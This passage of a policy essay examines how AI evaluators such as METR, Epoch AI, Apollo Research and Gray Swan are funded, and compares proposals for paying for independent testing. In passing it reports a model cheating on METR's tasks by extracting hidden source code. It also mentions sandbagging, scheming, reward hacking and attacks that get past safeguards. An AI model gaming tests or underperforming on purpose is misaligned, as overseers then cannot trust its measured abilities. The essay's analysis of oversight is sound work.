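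METR's named donors include the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and the UK government's AISI. METR also has a small contract with the European AI Office to advise on assessing loss of control. AI companies give METR no cash but supply "significant free tokens", the fragments of text by which they charge for using a model.

METR has tightened its rule on individual donors. In 2025 it was open to gifts from AI companies' employees, provided they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts stayed below half of its funding. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it now refuses any donation made by, or at the direction of, an employee of a company that builds the most advanced models. Under the old rule, people with shares in the companies METR tests could in principle have supplied nearly half of its budget. The new rule excludes well-paid people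 who know the subject, but METR can more easily do without their money with $71 million coming from others.

The rule does not mention investors. Jaan Tallinn, the main funder behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Eric Schmidt, who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, also invested in it. Both organisations support METR. There is no sign that either man has tried to influence METR, and it has published an unfavourable verdict on Anthropic. But outsiders cannot easily judge how much any donor matters, because METR mostly doesn't say how much each one gave. Its confidentiality policy covers funding as well as model access and relations with AI companies (METR, 2026).

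### Did the donors choose the subject?

METR looks mainly for signs that an AI system could act against its developers' wishes and get away with it. The donors probably did not choose this subject. In March 2023, a year and a half before the Audacious grant, METR's team was already testing whether GPT-4 and Claude could copy themselves and gather resources without human help.

The donors more likely chose METR because of the risks it works on. In this way, donors can influence which risks get studied without steering anyone, much as WHO's donors did by giving mostly to work on infections. With a tenth of the money, METR might have the same priorities but would learn much less about them. The payer more clearly chose the risk in the European contract, which funds only work on loss of control.

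### What METR may publish

For a test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave METR (2026) the finished model and a version without its usual restrictions, and let METR see the model's raw reasoning. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report.

METR wanted to estimate the model's "time horizon", the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with the cheating:

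| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR published all three results and called none of them robust. It is hard to say which one OpenAI would have preferred, since a long time horizon could help sell the model and a short one could reassure people who worry about it. METR also concluded that the model did not reach the "critical" level for AI self-improvement, but OpenAI had defined that level.

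METR did not change its conclusions after OpenAI's review, and the two had an informal understanding that OpenAI was checking only for confidential information. Legally, though, OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the test as robust formal oversight.

In May 2026, METR (2026) used confidential material from Anthropic to review the company's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic kept working with METR, which tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September and reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next risk report that autumn.

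### Epoch AI and the FrontierMath dispute

Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, publishes data on AI and builds tests of what models can do. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more, nearly all with amounts. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, has given $47.8 million since 2022, about 96% of the listed total. Almost half of that came in a single grant in October 2026. Epoch also earns money from contracts, so Coefficient Giving's share of its total income is smaller, but Epoch would probably have to lay off most of its staff without those grants.

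Coefficient Giving does not build AI models and has no obvious reason to want a flattering result for any of them, though its main backer, Dustin Moskovitz, invested in Anthropic in 2021. The funding that caused trouble for Epoch, however, was a contract with OpenAI.

In November 2024 Epoch published FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems on which the best models scored under 2%. The paper did not mention that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored about 25%, and the same day Epoch updated the paper to acknowledge OpenAI's support.

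In January 2025, critics pointed out publicly that some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. He said Epoch should have bargained harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI also had most of the problems and solutions, and had verbally agreed not to train its models on them. Epoch promised to check OpenAI's scores using problems whose solutions OpenAI had not seen.

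Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%, lower than the December version. This gap is weak evidence of cheating, because OpenAI had given the December version more computing power and the two tests used different selections of problems. A developer can also benefit from holding the questions without training on them, because it can see which kinds of mathematics its model gets wrong and work on those.

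Epoch now promises to disclose any research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. In 2026 it listed two more FrontierMath projects with OpenAI, an audit of the data and a verifier for a new set of open problems. It prefers projects that leave it full editorial control, and aims to charge at least what consultants do so that it does not subsidise its clients. Epoch also has a financial stake in the industry it measures. It invests some of its money in semiconductor and AI shares because it expects them to gain value when its work matters most.

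FrontierMath measures a skill that AI companies like to advertise, which is one reason a company might pay for such a test. Companies have less reason to pay for a test of how often a chatbot gives bad medical advice. OpenAI's funding therefore probably affected what Epoch measured, whether or not it affected any score.

### Evaluators that sell their work

Apollo Research, a British evaluator, studies "scheming", in which an AI system secretly works against its developers. It chose deceptive AI as its subject in its first year (Apollo Research, 2024). According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally charges clients a fair market price. It refuses fees that depend on the result and takes no grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. It keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off evaluations of that company.

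A fee that does not depend on the result removes one reason for leniency, but a disappointed client can still hire someone else next time. The pressure to be lenient may be greater for Apollo than for a factory auditor in Gujarat, because only a handful of companies build the most advanced models. Apollo also offers a monitoring product called Watcher, and finding that a client's own monitoring is poor could help sell it. Medicare officials worried about a similar conflict when hospital accreditors sold advice.

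In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let staff from Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire examine its systems from the inside. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the publication terms, under which OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may tell readers how the cuts affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. On paper these terms are better than METR's terms in June.

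Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work to judge how well OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the measure of success used in training). Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also passes on a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

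Gray Swan, a company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, tests how easily people can trick AI systems into breaking their rules. AI developers and other businesses buy its tests, along with software that blocks such attacks. It also runs public contests with cash prizes. In a 2025 contest organised with AISI, entrants launched 1.8 million attacks on agents built with 22 models, and more than 60,000 of the attacks worked.

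Gray Swan sells protection, so it has a commercial reason to find many weaknesses. But it also needs AI developers as customers, which gives it a reason to be lenient, and the public learns the results of its private tests mostly through the developers' own reports. One of its founders, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and became chairman of the board's safety committee.

| Body | Who pays | In-kind support | Main subjects tested | What it can publish |
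|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donors, including AISI; a small EU contract | Free tokens; access to unreleased models | Loss of control, and what AI agents can do alone | Anything based on public information; companies may review the rest |
| Epoch AI | Mostly Coefficient Giving; contracts, some with AI companies | None on its list of funders | General abilities, such as mathematics | Usually everything, with full editorial control |
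| Apollo Research | Clients, including AI companies | At OpenAI, unreleased models, training records and computing | Scheming | At OpenAI, its conclusions, after cuts for confidentiality |
| Gray Swan | AI developers, other businesses and contest sponsors | Access to developers' models | Attacks that get past safeguards | Contest results; clients control most private ones |

### Harms that few of them measure

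These evaluators test many of the same risks that AI companies ask outsiders to test. OpenAI says outside testers of GPT-5 covered long-running autonomous work, scheming, deception, laboratory biology and hacking. Its list does not include bias, privacy or the effects of chatbots on people who depend on them. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, OpenAI named the American and British institutes, METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs as its outside testers. Companies can therefore add testers without testing for many more kinds of harm.

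Other researchers do study social harms. A 2025 survey by Anka Reuel and colleagues of who measures AI's effects on society compared 186 reports by developers on new models with 183 evaluations published after release. Developers' reporting was thin, and had declined on bias and environmental damage. Academics and non-profits covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more thoroughly. But outsiders could not reliably determine where training data came from, the working conditions of content moderators, or the energy used in training, because only the developers had the information.

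Many academics test public chatbots for bias using ordinary research grants, but evaluators that get early access to models rarely do. More money would help close that gap, but it would do much less to close a second one, in testing for harms that only a company's internal records can reveal.

A third gap is geographical. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines 12 African evaluation projects and three joint tests by government AI institutes. For a 2025 test, Kenyan researchers designed tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated data into Kiswahili. Britain and Singapore led the testing, and there is no record that Kenya ran the models itself. African projects that designed an evaluation but did not control its computing, funding and model access were at most partly independent. An evaluator in this position can propose a test for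 a locally important harm but cannot repeat it when the next model comes out.

Military use is another harm that few private evaluators measure, and none of the four bodies in the table lists it among its main subjects. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) described the industry's move into military work as an emerging source of harm. The same index ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because the company works with a range of outside testers.

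### Is free access milder than cash?

Free tokens probably put less pressure on an evaluator than cash would, because if a company stopped supplying them, METR could buy tokens for any model on sale. With $71 million in new commitments, it could presumably afford many.

Evaluators cannot buy access to unreleased models. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluations since 2023, 12 of them done in partnership with the developers. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download. METR needs the company's permission each time it tests one of the strongest American models before release.

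Adan and colleagues similarly count a charitable grant as money the evaluator controls, because the donor cannot take it back during the funded period, but a company's credits as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the company can end them. By this measure, an evaluator could be freer with a one-year cash grant than with a year of free access.

The evidence that evaluators become lenient because they rely on companies for access to models is weak. METR criticised Anthropic's report, and Anthropic still let it test the next model. But Anthropic is only one company, and it had publicly promised to support outside testing, so cutting METR off would have been embarrassing. A company might be able to cut off a less prominent evaluator with less embarrassment.

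There is better evidence that access limits risk coverage. Uuk (2026) points out in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* that when METR tested OpenAI's o3 in 2025, it had too little information about how the model worked to detect "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs badly. According to GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, which reveals little about how companies use the models internally.

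Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that external tests run late in development could not have caught the problem behind a 2026 hack of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face that involved OpenAI's agents, because the problem arose much earlier. Apollo sells the deeper evaluations it recommends, but METR, which does not charge for them, reached much the same view.

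Even under the new arrangements, OpenAI still controls what outsiders see. METR may set its own priorities when it looks for misbehaviour, but only within one training run and with the access OpenAI agrees to. In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, but Mowshowitz argues that the agreements give them less.

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October for what it called a "breach of trust". One of them, Tomek Korbak, said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, while OpenAI denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the three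 had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators.

Rules on conflicts of interest tend to miss this kind of dependence. In March 2026 the European Commission drafted independence criteria for experts who will help it evaluate AI models. They cover shared ownership, management, resources and contracts over the previous 12 months. Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, objected that the criteria leave out research funding and access to computing. An expert whose research ran on a developer's free computing credits could therefore meet the criteria without having to disclose the credits.

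## Which ways of funding AI evaluation does the evidence favour?

The evidence best supports a compulsory levy on AI developers, with a neutral body to assign the evaluators and a protected share of the money for harms that no developer wants to study. No proposal under discussion in late 2026 has all three features, and the one closest to opening, a standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, seems to have none of them.

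### The proposals

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for a standards body like FINRA, the American brokers' self-regulator. As Nguyen and colleagues describe his plan, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of hacking, biological and deceptive abilities, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of releasing models in the United States. Hassabis wants industry to fund the body so that it can afford skilled staff and computing power, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The article also describes a similar White House plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped to develop, for a regulator that would report to the SEC. Officials had not settled how to fund it or what kinds of test it would require.

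The White House plan then stalled. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, advised President Trump against an industry standards body. A Chinese news article, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), adds that Nvidia's Jensen Huang also objected. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

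Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) without government oversight, and hope to open it by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. Its enforcement powers are unknown. The working group has not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself, though 李 reports that some members think CAISI has too few resources for the job.

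On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Meta and Nvidia, signed a voluntary accord that Trump called "morally binding". Each company promised to work with an "independent external auditor" and to have a committee of its board read the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord seems to leave each company free to choose its auditor, as Gujarat's factories were.

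Other proposals put an intermediary between the developer and the evaluator. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect a fee from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each job. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a non-profit AI Assessment Fund that would choose and pay the assessors. Companies would pay the fund perhaps 0.05% of what they invest in developing general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for companies investing $19 billion to $100 billion.

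Several US states have passed laws on independent verification organisations, which are licensed expert bodies that check whether an AI system meets set criteria. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) list the main laws in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. California will designate such organisations but does not oblige any company to use one. Connecticut authorised a pilot with up to five. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to undergo yearly independent audits of catastrophic risks. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill in Congress, would require an assessment every six months by organisations that the Commerce Department licenses. Kalkar's team wants to add a compulsory fund, with an administrator who assigns and pays the verifiers.

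Insurer-paid audits are the least developed idea. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that insurers could cut premiums for developers that undergo credible outside assessments, but the developers would presumably still pay the assessor. A model closer to IIHS would have insurers jointly fund a laboratory and choose its tests.

| Proposal | Who pays | Who picks the evaluator | Who picks the risks | Who sets the threshold |
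|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFA | Probably its members | Undecided | SAFA | SAFA |
| White House plan | Undecided; Hassabis suggests industry | The new body | The new body, with AI companies and Wall Street | The new body, under the SEC |
| September accord | Each company | Each company, it seems | Mostly each company | Mostly each company |
| Federal clearinghouse | Companies that opt in | The clearinghouse | Probably the clearinghouse | Probably the clearinghouse |
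| AI Assessment Fund | Developers, with some donors | The fund | The fund, through its approved methods | Standards still to be written |
| State verification laws | Mostly the developer | Mostly the developer | Legislatures and state agencies | Varies by state |
| Compulsory pool | Developers, by law | The fund's administrator | Legislators | Standards bodies; regulators and courts act on results |
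| Insurer-paid audits | Insurers, or developers seeking cheaper cover | Insurers | Insurers | Insurers, through their premiums |

### Does competition make verifiers stricter?

Supporters of verification organisations expect competition to improve the tests. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* predicts a "race to the top", in which governments set the required outcomes and licensed verifiers compete to check them. Fathom, which promotes the idea, suggests offering developers better insurance cover and some protection from lawsuits if they take part.

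Competition pushes verifiers to provide what their customers want. If the customers are developers, they may want a quick, easy pass, and Gujarat's auditors competed to supply one even though the state certified them all. Legal protection for developers that pass would make a pass more valuable, and in Bolton and colleagues' model of credit ratings, a more valuable rating creates a stronger incentive to inflate it. A strict licensing body could limit this, but it would need to recheck verifiers' work often enough to deter them from giving easy passes.

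The clearinghouse, the AI Assessment Fund and the compulsory pool all take the choice of evaluator away from the developer. The pool's rules are the most detailed. Verifiers would submit a plan and a price, and a committee would consider the price only after judging the plan adequate. A developer could object to a verifier with a conflict of interest or poor qualifications, but could not choose its own. The pool would pay for completed stages of work, with no bonus for a favourable finding or for finding more failures.

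Having a committee choose the evaluator is less strict than the random assignment in Gujarat, because a committee can have favourites. It may still be unavoidable for AI, because some systems need specialist evaluators. Any qualified engineer could sample a chimney's emissions, but an AI tutor for schools needs an evaluator who understands teaching, and there may be only two of them. Where there are several qualified candidates, drawing one at random would work.

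Developers are moving away from neutral assignment. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Anthropic arranged with the consulting firm Accenture this autumn to set up a full evaluation practice, after Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to host outside evaluators. An evaluator that exists because of a developer is far from neutrally assigned, however good its staff are.

### Payers who can walk away

The clearinghouse would assign auditors neutrally but charge only companies that opt in. A company that disliked its auditor could not demand another, but it could leave, and then the clearinghouse would lose a fee and the public would lose an audit. The AI Assessment Fund has the same weakness, since it would lose $50 million a year if a company investing $100 billion left. American savings banks did much the same when they changed charters to switch regulators.

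The companies most willing to join will probably be those with the least to hide. In Gujarat, the factories that bought honest audits seem to have been the clean ones. SAFA may face a milder version of this problem. According to 李, its planners do not expect to cover Meta or many developers of open models in the first round, though they might later if those developers' models became capable enough. Those developers may have good reasons to stay out, such as suspecting that three rivals would write the rules to suit themselves.

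Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, notes that an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, already includes every major American developer except xAI. The forum lacks the legal authority, compulsory membership and government supervision that make FINRA more than a club. SAFA would add more standards but apparently none of these features. Hassabis's original plan would have fixed part of the problem once participation became a condition of release.

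Funders can be held to their commitments without a law. Meta put $130 million, meant to cover six years, into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals over deleted posts. Meta can still decline to top up the trust, so the board is independent for only a few years at a time. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a company promise both money and access for several years in one agreement, so that it could not quietly withdraw either. Evaluators such as METR would benefit from that protection, since they fear losing access more than losing money.

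### A levy of 0.1%

If the leading developers together earned $100 billion a year from AI, a law charging them 0.1% of it would raise $100 million a year. That is ten times the most that CAISI can spend in 2026, five times what the House science committee has voted to authorise for it, and more than AISI's ordinary budget of about $80 million.

A further rule would reserve 20% of the fund for harms that neither a developer nor a government agency is likely to pay anyone to measure. The fund's administrator would set aside $20 million as the levy came in, before anyone could bid for it. A committee without developers on it would publish a list of eligible harms, such as emotional dependence on chatbots or failures in languages that few paying customers speak. It would award multi-year grants, because these harms take time to measure. Unspent money would stay in the reserve.

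The rule matters most when demand for prerelease testing is high. If that testing needed $95 million, $5 million would be left for the other harms without the rule and $20 million with it. To follow the rule, the fund would have to postpone $15 million of testing or seek a higher levy. Postponing tests is a drawback, since one of them might have found something dangerous.

The reserve restricts spending, as did the rule that hurt the FDA's monitoring in the 1990s, but it is meant to have the opposite effect. Nobody seems to have tried a reserve quite like this, so the evidence for it is mainly the damage the FDA rule did.

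A percentage levy also works differently from a fixed sum when money runs short. Suppose four developers earn $45 billion, $30 billion, $15 billion and $10 billion, and the largest avoids the levy. The table's figures are in millions of dollars, except the rate.

| | All four pay | Largest leaves, rate stays fixed | Largest leaves, budget stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total levy | 100 | 55 | 100 |
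| Reserve for neglected harms | 20 | 11 | 20 |
| All other testing | 80 | 44 | 80 |
| Bill for the second-largest developer | 30 | 30 | 55 |
| Rate on revenue | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.18% |

At a fixed rate, the reserve and the other testing each lose 45% of their funding. If the law guaranteed the reserve $20 million instead of 20%, funding for other testing would fall by 56%, to $35 million. That would repeat the FDA's mistake, though the cuts would fall on different work. Fixing the whole budget avoids the cut but nearly doubles the remaining developers' bills.

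The reserve could also replace existing funding. If foundations now spend $15 million a year on the same harms and stop because the levy covers them, the reserve adds only $5 million. An administrator under pressure could relabel ordinary testing as work on a neglected harm. Publishing the list of harms and every grant would make relabelling easier to spot, though it would not prevent it.

Using revenue as the base favours some developers. A company that gives its model away owes little, however dangerous the model is, and a company that sells advertising can argue that almost none of its income comes from AI. Koivula and Tlaie's base, investment in AI, would collect more from both. At their rate of 0.05%, $200 billion of investment would raise the same $100 million. But much of that investment goes into data centres that are also used for other work, so companies would dispute this base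 too.

Kalkar's compulsory pool would keep one of its five budget accounts as a reserve for repeating tests, responding to incidents and retesting. Neither the funders nor the original evaluator could veto this work. The reserve would protect the kind of rechecks that kept Gujarat's auditors honest, but it would not necessarily pay for testing harms that nobody tested the first time. Nguyen and colleagues' call for protected funding for tests of privacy and other rights comes closer to covering those harms.

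The compulsory pool is based partly on the FDA's drug fees, a model to use with care because drug companies help set the agency's goals. An AI levy would be safer if developers could comment on its goals like anyone else but not negotiate them. Kalkar's team also cites the audit board, the PCAOB, which is a better model for this purpose because the SEC must approve its levy and budget.

### What insurers would and would not look for

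An AI insurer would care about harms that customers claim for, such as fraud, data leaks and damage to someone else's business. It might also test for discrimination if victims could sue the employer that used the model. The British and American governments dropped that subject from their institutes' priorities. Insurers would have much less reason to study loneliness, or political manipulation spread thinly over millions of people.

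Catastrophes are a harder problem for insurers. Koivula and Tlaie note that AI risks can be systemic and global, unlike the local risks of driving. A hypothetical insurer covers 1,000 drivers, each with a 1% chance a year of a $10,000 claim. It expects to pay $100,000 a year and will hardly ever pay more than twice that. It also covers 1,000 firms that all use the same AI model, with a 1% chance a year that a flaw in the model leads to a $10,000 claim from every firm. It again expects to pay $100,000 a year, but in a year when the flaw causes claims, it pays $10 million.

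An insurer can protect itself by excluding disasters from its cover or capping what it pays for them, and then it has little reason to fund tests for the risk of one. Koivula and Tlaie therefore want stronger liability laws before relying on insurers. Even under strong laws, a disaster could cost more than the developer and its insurer could pay together.

Under the compulsory pool, insurers would read the findings, a role that suits them better. They would see the results relevant to how a customer uses a system and use them to set premiums. A bad result would then cost the developer money, but insurers' claims would not determine which harms evaluators looked for.

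### Keeping industry money out of the definition of "safe"

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would divide the work into safety specifications, shared equipment and the evaluations themselves, and fund each separately. Only neutral, non-industry money would pay for the specifications, which define "safe" and "tested". Industry would pay for common test equipment, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering group that builds benchmarks, so that different evaluators' results could be compared. Public-interest institutions would run the evaluations. Nguyen and her co-authors would pair RAND's experience with secret research with the Center for Democracy & Technology's experience with civil rights.

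Of all the proposals, ending developers' funding of the people who write the specifications deals most directly with the severity threshold, which developers now mostly set for themselves. Developers could still lobby those people, but they could no longer threaten to withhold their pay.

Equipment and specifications cannot be fully separated. If a company pays for shared hacking tests but not shared bias tests, hacking becomes cheaper for everyone to measure, whichever risks the specifications list. OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath worked a little like this, because it gave the whole field a better measure of mathematical ability. One remedy would be to have the specification writers decide which equipment to build and have industry pay for it without a say in the choice.

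The neutral money must also come from a government or donors, and both have their own priorities among risks. Writing specifications is probably cheap compared with running tests, so several governments and foundations could share the cost, even if all of them were small. Nguyen and colleagues also want to reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups. They think the public would not trust a body that examines only what companies and security agencies fear and ignores jobs, privacy and inequality.

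### Who could undo it?

A levy protects an evaluator from annual budget fights, but someone still has to approve the budget and appoint the people in charge. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Berkeley law professor Gadinis (2026) argues that any federal AI regulator would answer to the president. He reads *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided by the Supreme Court in June 2026, as leaving the Federal Reserve the only agency outside White House control. He points to accounting standards as an alternative.

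An international committee of accountants began writing accounting standards in 1973, and for 25 years the profession ran the committee itself. The SEC then refused to recognise the standards unless the committee changed how it was run. From 2001 its members worked full time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and took their salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009 a group of securities regulators gained a veto over appointments, but no power over the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require them.

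This design separates the writers from both the industry and any single government, so they are better protected than the PCAOB. But the club changed because a powerful regulator refused to accept its rules. SAFA would open without government oversight, and the White House has shown little interest in applying such pressure. The accounting board writes standards but does not inspect anyone, so AI would still need evaluators and a way to pay them.

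The Federation of American Scientists responds differently to the same court rulings. Because agencies are losing their independence, it wants Congress to have them oversee accredited private auditors instead of doing all the testing themselves. A hostile president could still weaken the clearinghouse that accredits the auditors by appointing a director who approves lenient ones. The Federation's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a publicly funded alternative, a research centre outside the civil service that could compete with industry for staff. The centre would address the complaint that government cannot hire, but it would depend on federal money and a supportive Commerce Department.

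Dividing authority over evaluation among several bodies probably protects it better than perfecting one. Repealing the Illinois audit rule would not affect California's register, and repealing both would not affect the European AI Office's powers. A federal law that overrode the states would remove most of that protection in the United States, so a levy included in such a law could leave evaluation better funded but easier to shut down.

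### Should the industry run it?

The Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, published two criticisms of self-regulation in September 2026. In *Fear Itself*, Wilkins (2026) argues that AI companies are warning about their own technology while asking for more room to regulate themselves. Wilkins wants public authority over AI, with workers and civil society taking part. In *Financial Crises Teach Us*, Steele (2026) is less hostile to self-regulation. He thinks self-regulatory organisations could do a narrow job as part of a wider system, but worries that a badly designed one would lock in the advantages of a few large companies and their investors.

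FINRA's recent history supports some of this suspicion. In November 2026 it asked the SEC to let industry representatives hold a majority on its board, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). The current public majority dates from a 1996 enforcement case against FINRA's predecessor. If the SEC agrees, FINRA will give up one of its main safeguards just as the AI companies are copying its model.

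The libertarian Cato Institute worries about the opposite change. In 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power over the self-regulators' rules and discipline, and authority then moved steadily from the private bodies to the government. Both histories can be true, because a self-regulator's independence from its members and its independence from its supervisor can both shift over the decades. The founding design therefore matters less than who can change it later.

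Supporters reply that industry money comes quickly, in large amounts and with access. The speed and size are hard to dispute. The three companies hope to open SAFA within months, while the CAISI bill still has to pass both chambers and then receive an appropriation. A levy of 0.1% would raise ten times what CAISI spends. Nguyen and colleagues, who want to keep industry out of the specifications, accept that industry can fund and staff most of what is missing.

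Access is the weaker argument for company funding, because companies have given METR and AISI access to unreleased models without paying them fees. Laws can also compel access, as the EU's now does. If a company offers access only to a body that it funds and helps to govern, that is a reason to make access compulsory.

A self-regulator might still be better than nothing while legislators argue. If SAFA agrees on common incident reports and a shared list of tests, a later public body could adopt them. But legislators might then treat the problem as solved. 李 cites an unnamed person who worked with the Frontier Model Forum and who similarly complained that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by setting up another organisation. Stan reports that Bill Gates has also said self-regulation will not be enough.

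### Where drugs, banks and cars are poor guides

Neutral assignment should work less well for AI than it did for pollution, because AI has far fewer firms. Gujarat had hundreds of factories and 34 audit firms in the experiment's second year, so an auditor assigned at random might not see the same factory again for years. Only a handful of companies develop advanced AI, and perhaps three evaluators can examine one thoroughly. If a neutral body drew one of three evaluators at random every six months, an evaluator that had annoyed a developer would have a 91% chance of being assigned to it again within three years, compared with 16% if there were 34 evaluators. The evaluator could not lose the job by being strict, but it would soon need help from the same company's staff. Rules that compel developers to cooperate therefore matter more for AI.

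The AI industry is also too small for anonymous reporting. The PCAOB can publish an overall failure rate without revealing much about any one company, but if an AI evaluator reported failures at one developer in four, readers would quickly guess which developers it meant.

AI products keep changing after they are evaluated. By contrast, a drug's active ingredient is the same ten years after approval, and IIHS could apply its side-crash rating to five model years of the Altima. Kalkar and colleagues want each finding to apply only to a particular version of an AI system in a particular use, with a fresh review after an update. A levy suits this repeated evaluation better than a fee per test. Nguyen and colleagues would certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring rather than a single model at one point in time. The drawback is that a developer, like an accredited laboratory, can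 follow excellent procedures and still miss a danger.

AI tests also go out of date, because developers can train models until they pass almost every item on an old benchmark. Gujarat's limit on particles, by contrast, was as easy to apply at the end of the experiment as at the start. The levy would have to keep paying for new tests, or evaluators would soon be reporting meaningless near-perfect scores.

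More funding leads to more testing only if evaluators can find people to hire. The FDA's drug centre struggled to fill posts even though it could recruit from a large supply of doctors and statisticians. The shortage is worse in AI, where people who understand the strongest models mostly work for the companies that build them. According to 李, SAFA's planners have considered METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and Paul Christiano, an adviser to CAISI, as possible scientific advisers, although the planners may not have approached either of them. If the same few experts advise the industry body, the government body and the independent evaluators, separate funding will give less independence than it appears to.

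A sudden $100 million for AI evaluation could mainly raise salaries. Nguyen and colleagues suggest scholarships in return for public service, and conflict-of-interest rules to stop people from using evaluation jobs as a route to jobs at AI developers. These measures would take years to work, so a new levy should probably start small and grow. Koivula and Tlaie add that developers' former employees often hold shares they cannot sell for some time, which gives them a financial stake in an evaluation's result even when the fund pays their wages.

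Crash ratings are public, so researchers can check them for suspicious clusters of scores that barely pass. But a test that shows how a model helps someone make a weapon cannot be made public. Nguyen and colleagues point out that FINRA examinations have never produced a national security secret. They propose three levels of disclosure: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of dangerous abilities. They want these levels in place before the first classified finding, because officials tend to classify more when nobody has set limits.

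Secrecy can also cover things that need no protection. In August the Cato Institute (2026) complained that the White House's evaluation framework would not disclose its criteria, its evaluators or which companies it covered. Publishing these details would reveal nothing about how to build a weapon. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether an evaluator is neutral, let alone whether its results are right.

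A second evaluator with security clearance could partly replace the public data used to check evaluators in other industries. It would repeat a sample of the secret tests on the same version of the model, much as the engineering colleges rechecked Gujarat's auditors, and publish only how often its results matched the first evaluator's, while keeping the findings secret. For AI, this would be slow and would draw on the same limited supply of evaluators.
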